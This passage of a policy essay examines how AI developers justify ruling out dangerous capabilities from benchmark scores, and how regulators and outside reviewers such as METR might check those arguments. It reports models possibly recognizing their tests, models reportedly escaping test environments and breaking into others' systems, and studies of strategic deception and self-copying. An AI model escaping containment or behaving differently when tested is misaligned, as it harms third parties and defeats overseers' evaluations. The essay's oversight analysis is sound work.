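| The reference model's own risks are acceptable. | Partly. A recent model needs a full assessment. A model on the market before July 10, 2025 doesn't, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. |
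| Both models' scores are accurate. | Yes. The benchmarks have to meet the Code's general standard for evaluations. |
| The new model would also score no higher on fresh questions. | Yes, by allowing for measurement error. |
| A model that scores no higher is no better at the dangerous task. | Partly. The benchmarks must be relevant, but the developer doesn't need evidence that they rank models correctly by the dangerous skill. |
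| Equal ability means equal risk. | Yes, by considering new scenarios and differences between the models. |
| A model of equal risk can do without the extra duties. | No. The drafters decided this for everyone. |

The exemption sensibly relies on rankings instead of exact scores, and it requires a separate comparison for each risk. The developer still needs a reason to think that the ranking on the benchmark matches the ranking on the dangerous task. Two models might score the same on a quick multiple-choice test even though only one can carry out a long attack without supervision.

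The Code's treatment of older models is harder to defend. Like the rabbit eye test, they escape the assessment that their successors need because they were already in use. A model from early 2025 may well be safe, but its age isn't evidence of that, and the benchmark comparison can only show that the new model is about as safe as the old one.

"Light-weight" benchmarks create a statistical problem. Suppose a benchmark has 40 exercises, and the true success rate is 30 percent for the reference model and 40 percent for the new model. If the results are independent, the new model will score no higher than the reference model about one time in five, despite being more capable. Using five separate benchmarks would almost eliminate this error, because the new model would have to score no higher than the reference model on all of them. But a new model exactly as capable as the reference model would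 pass each comparison only 55 percent of the time, and all five about 5 percent of the time.

Most developers of equally capable models would therefore want to rely on the margin of error. The Code allows a negligible one, but it also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which would push the acceptable score down instead of up. A bigger benchmark would reduce this conflict. If both models have a true success rate of 30 percent, the number of questions that would give the developer an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the new model is less than 5 points better is roughly

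$$\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}040$$

The developer could use fewer questions if both models answer the same set, since they would often get the same ones wrong. A thousand automatically graded questions can still be cheap to run, so the exemption could keep its main advantage.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers that it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. This is another default rule that lets an obligation stay lifted after the argument for lifting it has failed. Six months may be reasonable when the developer has only lost access to information about the reference model, but it is far too long when the model turns out to help people build weapons.

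### The missing link between the parts

Signatories must supply most of the material for a validity argument. They describe scenarios in which the model could cause harm, explain how they tested it, define their tiers and justify the release. But the Code doesn't explicitly require them to connect a test, the capability it measures and the decision in a single argument. Its glossary also has no entry for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended ability.

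Suppose the developer's scenario is a beginner attacking a hospital, its test is the 40 exercises, and its tier is "can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks". The developer reports that the test is internally valid, documents how it differs from real networks, and justifies the tier by explaining how much harm such attacks could do. It then states that its model's score of 12 out of 40 is below the cutoff of 28. Each part might be good, but the developer hasn't explained why a model that could automate these attacks would have to solve at least 28 exercises, which is the kind of gap Reynolds warns about.

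Developers can fill this gap voluntarily, and OpenAI did much of the work when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability. By contrast, METR's (2025) template for a safety framework is based mainly on the Code and has separate parts for analyzing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and claiming the exemption. Because the template follows the Code's structure, a company could complete every part without explaining how the parts connect.

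The AI Office could probably close the gap without changing the text, since Measure 7.2 already calls for a "detailed justification", and the Code's own terms require interpreting it in light of its purpose. The AI Office could announce that a justification is detailed enough only if, for each score it relies on, the developer names the capability and explains why the score is evidence of that capability and why the capability is below the tier. A developer that has thought about its tests should be able to write this in a few pages.

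### Arguing against classification

All these duties start with a measure of training compute, not a test score. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. With its notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, so if its arguments don't convince the Commission, the Commission rejects them and the duties apply.

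The Commission itself can also designate a model, including after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with new reasons.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider's best argument would often be that its model is well behind them. The provider needs only a ranking to show this, as with the exemption in Appendix 2, but still has to explain why its benchmarks cover the abilities that matter.

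Such arguments may become common. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, taking capabilities into account, and giving providers a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. A fast procedure would help a company with an inefficiently trained, unremarkable model, but it would make careful review harder unless the AI Office gets many more technical staff, which the chairs also wanted.

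### What critics wanted from the drafters

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of whether a company is complying, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This avoided tying the Code to benchmarks that would soon be obsolete, but it made the quality of the written justifications much more important.

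One dispute was over whether the Code should require outside testing. Some in the industry wanted it only to encourage such testing, because the Act doesn't prescribe a method, qualified evaluators were scarce, and criteria for judging the validity of their tests were still being developed. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, proposed requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company can't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The final text is closer to interface's position, though it exempts similarly safe models. The industry's point about validity was fair, but it applies equally to companies' own tests.

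ACM Europe TPC (2024), a policy committee of computer scientists, objected that "long horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" was too generic a name for a dangerous capability, since businesses routinely use machine learning to forecast demand. The final Code still lists almost the same phrase as a possible source of risk, so developers have to define the construct themselves by working out which kind of planning to test. The committee also wanted domain experts to help make sure evaluations are fit for purpose, and the final Code requires evaluation teams to have relevant domain knowledge.

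CDT Europe (2024), a civil-society group, pressed the drafters to put protections for fundamental rights into practice. The final Code makes every signatory assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory has to assess other risks to fundamental rights only if it identifies them as systemic. For those risks, it can use other criteria where capability tiers aren't suitable, so it may have no test to validate.

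### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

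The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and calls them legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for ignoring one or giving misleading answers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to August 24 and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, so it isn't entirely clear how binding these were.

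One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The other covered safety and security. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the AI Office asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release.

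The Commission then inquired into the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry in October. On November 6 the Commission asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, partly because companies don't always know what their agents are doing. This also weakens Measure 7.6, since a company can't update its justification in response to an incident it hasn't noticed.

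KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received replies on November 24 and also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. That is close to what Measure 7.6 requires. But none of the questions officials have described is about whether a test measures the capability a developer claims to have ruled out.

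In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

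If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the models itself under Article 92. It would then need its own argument linking the test results to the danger, because it would have to give reasons for any restriction and defend them if the companies sued.

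## Who would review the arguments

An outsider can check a rule-out claim in three ways, all of which people call audits. For the developer whose model solved 12 of the 40 hacking exercises, a tester could *rerun the test* to see whether the model scores 12 again. An auditor could *check compliance* by comparing what the developer did with what it promised in its safety policy. A reviewer could *judge the reasoning* by asking whether a score of 12 shows that the model can't break into company networks, and whether the developer can therefore do without the security duties.

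Suppose the developer's policy allows the model ten minutes per exercise. The tester gets 12 again, and the auditor confirms that the developer followed the policy. Only the reviewer has a reason to object that criminals have more than ten minutes.

The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year. It similarly distinguishes between whether a framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company adheres to it, but the company makes both assessments itself. Outsiders can judge reasoning, as peer reviewers of school tests and ICCVAM's panels on toxicity tests do. But appointing an outsider isn't enough, since the Nimrod's adviser signed without reading.

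### Four candidates

A law could assign the review to a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, a state-licensed private auditor, or a standing panel of experts. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong on testing, and can use classified knowledge of weapons | By agreement, unless a law compels developers | Good from developers, weaker from ministers who want AI investment | Fast if it has the staff | None unless a law grants it |
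| Nonprofit evaluator | Strong, but few people | Whatever the developer agrees to | Good if it takes no fees, but it needs continued access | Weeks to months | None, though it can publish its disagreement |
| Licensed auditor | Strong on procedure, probably weak on what a test measures | Good if a law opens the records | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Predictable, often yearly | Can refuse a certificate, if the law requires one |
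| Standing panel | Broad, including measurement and biology | Through the regulator | Good if the regulator screens and pays the members | Slow, because members have other jobs | Advises a regulator that has it |

If experts validate each test only once, as toxicologists do, a panel seems the best choice for that job. A government institute or a nonprofit could then quickly check each new model. For biological weapons, the government institute has a clear advantage because some of the evidence is secret.

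The regulator could make the decision, and none of these reviewers would need a veto. But the exemption would start only once the reviewers accept the argument or the regulator publishes specific reasons for overruling them. EU institutions already must give such reasons to reject their scientific advisers' conclusions.

### METR's review of a staff survey

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the best public record of an outsider judging a developer's reasoning about AI risk. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotaging people's work or safeguards. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main objection was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's tests, which would make them weaker evidence of how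 it behaves elsewhere.

The most instructive case is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and so was not close to fully automating AI research. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

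METR found problems at almost every step:

- *The answers were too coarse.* The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent and one who thought it was 0.1 percent would tick the same box, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the risk was very low.
- *Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.* Five employees at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.
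- *The wording leaned one way.* The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- *AI research stood in for all research.* METR thought that AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted an explicit argument for this, ideally with evidence.
- *The threshold was in the wrong place.* If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation.

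Following up on odd answers can make a survey more accurate, but following up only on the worrying ones can leave the count too low. In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, 20 think that a model meets the threshold and 80 think it doesn't. If a tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, the survey shows 26 worrying answers, 8 of them mistaken. Talking only to those 26 people would correct the count to 18, which is closer to the true 20 but still misses the 2 people who mistakenly gave a reassuring answer. The error would grow if employees felt pressure to reassure their employer. METR had no reason to expect strong pressure at Anthropic, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

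Someone who knows about surveys but nothing about AI could see most of these faults, which is a good reason to include measurement experts on a review panel.

METR rated each major claim in Anthropic's report on whether the evidence was clearly presented, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It could rate the evidence and the reasoning as sufficient or as having "significant" or "critical" issues. METR found no critical issues, which would have made it significantly disagree with the report's conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

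METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't have had the evidence from public use. METR also has to infer abilities from scores in its own evaluations, and nobody was reviewing METR in this case.

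METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never answered directly, so it wrote a second version of its review that dropped one significant and one minor objection. It kept its objections to the coarse answers and the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, surveying more people, using neutral wording, and tracking earlier signs of progress, such as the efficiency of algorithms.

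All this took nine weeks, from March 6, when Anthropic shared its supporting documents, to publication on May 8. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the argument didn't cover.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results of its monitoring for faster progress. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this material from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

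METR got much more access that autumn, when it investigated how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account, which lists scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

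This gives some support to METR's objection in May that a company shouldn't wait for full automation before it worries. Based on the findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public version could not have found this out.

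METR's judgment also depended on how much information it had access to. Its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail, so it has little confidence in its current view. A reviewer who stopped halfway would have reported a different conclusion, perhaps with just as much confidence.

In exchange for the access, Anthropic could redact anything in the report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a defense by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies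 how to go faster.

Anthropic also decides whether a review happens. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose the board, can request one. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when thezvi wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, although METR later reviewed two of the report's sections.

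### What laws and pledges require

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. They also can't depend on the signatory financially or managerially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Whether that counts as financial dependence probably depends on whether METR could do its work without this access and free use.

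A signatory is also exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This may require very little. The developer whose model solved 12 exercises against a cutoff of 28 could lower the cutoff to 20 as a precaution and still release the model. The lower cutoff wouldn't help if the missing evaluator would have got the model to solve 31, which is above even the original cutoff.

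Appendix 3.5 therefore covers part of the validity argument. Outside evaluators can find a grading error or elicit a higher score, but they don't have to judge whether the score justifies the decision. The AI Office has to judge that when it reads the developer's justification.

American state legislators have focused on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are suited to checking compliance, but they would assess a score's validity only if auditors also had to judge whether the developer's tests support its conclusions. Annual audits could also come too late, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 only two months apart.

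California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers or their models. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. These organizations could have demanded validity arguments, but a developer could have looked for one that didn't. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct. It could make auditors more trustworthy without changing what they examine.

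In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could allow more extensive review. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by October 15 Anthropic had given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish assessments without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

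These evaluators could examine a whole validity argument, including the abandoned tests and bad results that a developer might leave out. But the announced terms cover access and publication, and don't require the evaluators to examine each threshold decision or allow them to stop one. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research is narrower but closer to a validity review, because Apollo will examine specific claims in a safety case.

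Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators can't own shares in Anthropic or receive funding from it. The company is also talking to other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, and will sort them into three tiers by their access and whether they need permission to publish. A regulator should give less weight to a favorable report from an evaluator that needed permission, because unfavorable ones might never be published.

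### Too few reviewers, and who pays them

METR's review took nine weeks, and a team working at that pace could review five or six arguments a year. If ten developers each release four models a year and make four rule-out claims for each, there would be 160 arguments to review each year, which would take about 28 teams. If a panel has already approved the tests, and a team needs only two weeks to check how they apply to a new model, six or seven teams would be enough. These estimates are rough, partly because METR's reviewers spent some of the nine weeks waiting for comments, but the difference is large enough that reviewers shouldn't start from scratch for every model.

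Reviewers may be scarcer than money. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR is a small organization that evaluates models, reviews risk reports, attacks developers' monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and now has staff working inside Anthropic. If METR misunderstands something, the same mistake could affect several of these checks. Training people from other fields would help, since many of the questions reviewers need to answer are about sampling, surveys and experimental design.

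Reviewers who depend on the companies they review have a reason to be lenient. Refusing fees doesn't completely remove that reason, because a developer can still withdraw access from a reviewer it dislikes. It would be better for all developers above a certain size to pay a levy to the regulator, which would choose the reviewers and guarantee their access. The Education Department already chooses the reviewers of state tests. Reviewers might then try to please the regulator, so they should be able to publish their findings without its approval.

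METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a partial improvement, a pilot in which four companies took part without the right to approve METR's publication. However, METR warns that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

### Arguments that reviewers can't publish

Some test questions and attack scenarios have to stay secret, and even sharing them with reviewers risks a leak. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers could read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises or at a government institute, and the rest on ordinary secure computers.

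The public could still see the claim, the verdict on each link, and which verdicts depend on secret evidence. Developers should also have to give a reason for each redaction. McCandlish's statement combines a commercial reason with a safety reason, and a regulator might let a developer hide a fact from everyone for safety reasons but only from competitors for commercial ones. The public would have to trust the reviewers about the secret parts, so it helps if more than one organization has seen them.

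### A rubric, and reviewers who disagree

Reviewers need common questions so that their verdicts don't depend on what each happens to notice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) offers a rubric that others could adapt. The team used Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to examine 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. For each study and property, three raters separately marked three kinds of validity as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote.

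Applied to the rule-out claim based on 12 of 40 exercises, the rubric might look like this:

| Kind of validity | Some of the questions | Possible mark |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability, or could something else explain the result? | Caution: the model may have lacked suitable tools. |
| Content | Does the test leave out important parts of the ability? | Insufficient: no exercise involves deceiving the staff. |
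| External | Is the setting realistic? Did the evaluators elicit the full ability? Could the model have recognized the test? | Caution: the networks have no defenders. |

A study's evidence is *speculative* if any of its marks is "insufficient". If most marks are "caution", the property is *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*, depending on what the study found. If most are "reasonable", it is *highly* plausible or implausible. The developer's evidence is speculative because its content mark is "insufficient". If the developer added exercises that involve deceiving staff and raised that mark to "caution", the capability would be rated weakly implausible, which still seems too little to lift an obligation.

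Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties as weakly plausible. They rated self-copying as speculative and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) as weakly implausible. The ratings describe the evidence on models up to mid-2025 and are not probabilities. No study achieved high external validity, and achieving it responsibly may be impossible for the most dangerous properties. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand equally strong evidence for every kind of risk.

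Marking studies more strictly can make a verdict less cautious. When Uuk and colleagues did so, their verdict on situational awareness changed from weakly to highly implausible, presumably because the studies that had found it lost most of their weight while the best study against it still counted. More generous marking could change the verdict to weakly plausible. For a rule-out claim, reviewers should therefore be stricter with evidence that a model lacks a capability than with evidence that it has one.

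The rubric also needs a question about the decision. Uuk and colleagues left out the consequences of using a test because they were judging claims rather than policies. They also left out comparison with an established standard because none exists for these properties. They present their rules as transparent rather than validated, so a regulator could adopt their questions but should be careful with the formula that combines the answers.

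Reviewers will disagree even with a rubric, as did the two who coded the same 46 benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues. A majority vote helps less if the reviewers share a source of error. Uuk and colleagues' raters scored independently, but they didn't keep their scoring strictly separate from an AI model's list of possible problems, so they might have missed the same fault.

How to combine the votes depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 60 percent chance of rejecting a bad argument and a 15 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one:

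| Rule for accepting an argument | Bad arguments rejected | Good arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three reviewers approve | 65 percent | 6 percent |
| All three approve | 94 percent | 39 percent |

A majority of reviewers is probably enough when the argument supports imposing affordable duties, which a developer can dispute while complying. Unanimity is safer when the argument would lift a duty, provided the developer can answer the objections and try again. The reviewers should also publish their separate marks, because two who reject the same argument may object to different links in it, and the developer would have to repair both.

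## Cost, delay and box-ticking across the cases

Suppose a regulator finds enough competent reviewers and requires a validity argument for every triggering score. A skeptic could still predict that the arguments will change very little, for five reasons:

- *They come too late.* A developer may have a launch date before it has test results, so its staff write the argument to fit the decision. Outside testers are also in a hurry. SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to test early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
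- *They are copies.* Once one argument passes review, other developers will reuse its wording, whether or not it fits their models.
- *They cost small developers most.* An argument that costs €500,000 takes 0.1 percent of a €500 million training budget but 10 percent of a €5 million one.
- *They go out of date.* METR needed nine weeks to review one of Anthropic's arguments, and by then Anthropic had a more capable model. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".
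- *They make weak evidence look rigorous.* *Measurement Without Validity* cites a test on which programs that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks. A developer could report a score on such a test with a narrow confidence interval and a page of references, and few readers would suspect a problem.

The accounting professor Michael Power explained how requirements turn into box-ticking in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the rapid spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors can't watch everything an organization does, so they check its records and internal controls, and the organization responds by making itself easy to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. In *decoupling*, the organization keeps the paperwork separate from its real work, so the audit changes nothing. In *colonization*, the audit changes the work too much, because people start doing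 whatever is easiest to document.

At a decoupled AI developer, a few people would write validity arguments while executives approved releases without reading the arguments, much as the Nimrod's adviser signed off a safety case it hadn't read. At a colonized developer, evaluators would give up laboratory trials with novices, which are expensive and produce messy results, in favor of multiple-choice questions that produce tidy statistics. Colonization would be worse, because the developer would know less about its model than before the requirement.

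Later research gives these worries some support. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent in eight hospitals that introduced a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their checklist use, and they reported very high compliance. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit the box-ticking theory but don't prove it, because the Ontario data are also compatible with a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death, and the earlier study had no comparison group.

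New York City requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software. A validity requirement would be just as easy to avoid if developers could decide which of their scores trigger obligations.

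### What the requirements changed

The fields that already demand such arguments differ in when the argument is due and in what happens without one:

| Case | When the argument is due | Reviewer | If it is missing or weak | Known time and cost | A decision it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State school tests | About six months after first use | Outside experts, who advise an official | The scores keep their effects while the state repairs the argument. | A heavy load for state staff, according to a former official | States have to supply missing evidence. The effect on schools is unclear. |
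| Hiring tests | After a challenge | A court | Under the 1978 Guidelines, a test with adverse impact is illegal. | Albemarle's expert spent half a day at the mill. | The Supreme Court found Albemarle's study inadequate. |
| Toxicity tests | Before official use | Independent experts, then OECD governments | The test doesn't become a guideline. | $300,000 to $500,000 per study on average, and often several years | An unreliable estrogen test stayed out of regulation. |
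| Chemical classifications | Before the announcement | A court, if someone sues | The court can annul the classification. | Nearly six years from the titanium dioxide rule to the final judgment | Courts struck down two classifications. |
| Offshore platforms | Before operation | The safety regulator | The platform can't operate. | Existing platforms had until November 1995. | The effect on accidents is unclear. |
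| AI developers' own policies | Around release | Mostly the developer | Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards when they couldn't rule out a capability. | Nine weeks for one METR review. OpenAI reports slower releases. | OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra after preliminary tests. |
| EU Code of Practice | By the time the model goes on the market | The AI Office | The model can stay on the market during the review. | Enforcement began only in August 2026. | None publicly known |

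The requirements changed decisions most clearly where somebody, such as the OECD's members or the courts, could refuse. Where the score stays in effect during the review, reviewers can mostly only ask for more evidence.

A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, though. The judges did not find that MDI or titanium dioxide is harmless. To measure the benefit, someone would have to compare similar decisions made with and without a required argument. For safety cases, the NASA-sponsored survey found mostly practitioners' opinions instead of such comparisons. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI, and the requirements are probably too new for that. The costs are also poorly documented, and the only average in the table is for toxicity tests.

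A regulator could measure part of the effect by planting arguments with known faults among those it sends out for review. If the reviewers caught 12 of 20, their true detection rate would probably be between 36 and 81 percent. That range is wide, but it would distinguish real review from box-ticking that passes nearly everything. Reviewers might also read more carefully if they knew that some arguments were planted.

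### One argument per test, with an expiry date

If experts validated each AI test only once, as toxicologists do with theirs, each developer would only need to add a short supplement about its model. The savings would be large for a test that many developers use. In October 2026 Scale AI, a data company, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale has already run it on roughly 30 leading models.

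Suppose a full argument for such a test costs €500,000 and a supplement costs €20,000. Thirty full arguments would cost €15 million, while one full argument and 30 supplements would cost €1.1 million, or about €37,000 per model. The regulator could pay for the shared full argument so that small developers wouldn't have to.

The supplement should cover only what depends on the model: whether it had seen the test questions, whether it recognized the test, what tools and time it had, and whether it works differently from the models in the original evidence. A developer can't copy these answers from a competitor. However, a mistake in the shared argument would affect all 30 models. The developers with low scores would have no reason to look for it, so the shared argument needs the most hostile review.

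Expiry dates on validity arguments would help stop people from relying on old tests out of habit. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often models produce toxic language. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, but it was still widely used after 2024. A validity argument might expire after six months, or sooner if the leading models solve nearly every question, the questions leak, or a low-scoring model turns out to be dangerous.

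An exemption should end when the argument behind it expires, because otherwise the developer would gain by letting the argument lapse. Renewal could become a formality, so it should require new results, not just a signature. Even then, an expiry date doesn't help if the argument was wrong from the start.

Compulsory counter-evidence could catch some misleading scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how a test's format can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 model both scored 59 percent on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, which had one correct answer per question. In SecureBio's recommended format, which requires all the correct answers, o3 later scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

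OpenAI chose its format before SecureBio had published a recommendation, so it wasn't ignoring one. But a developer that had to submit the strongest evidence against its own conclusion would have a reason to try the harder format too. A developer that searches carelessly for that evidence will find nothing, so an outsider with access to the model should also search.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

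A regulator could also demand less when less depends on the score. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, shows how this might work. It isn't binding, and it concerns AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence, but a benchmark score could take the place of the model's output. The framework has seven steps:

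1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk in the third step depends on *model influence*, which is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how bad a wrong decision would be.

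The draft illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. For Drug B, an AI model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A mistake could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium.

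Applied to the 40 invented hacking exercises, the scheme would give different ratings to different uses of the same score:

| Use of the score | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a developer's security duties because of the score alone | High | High | High |
| Lift the duties because of the score and a separate trial by professional hackers | Low | High | Medium |
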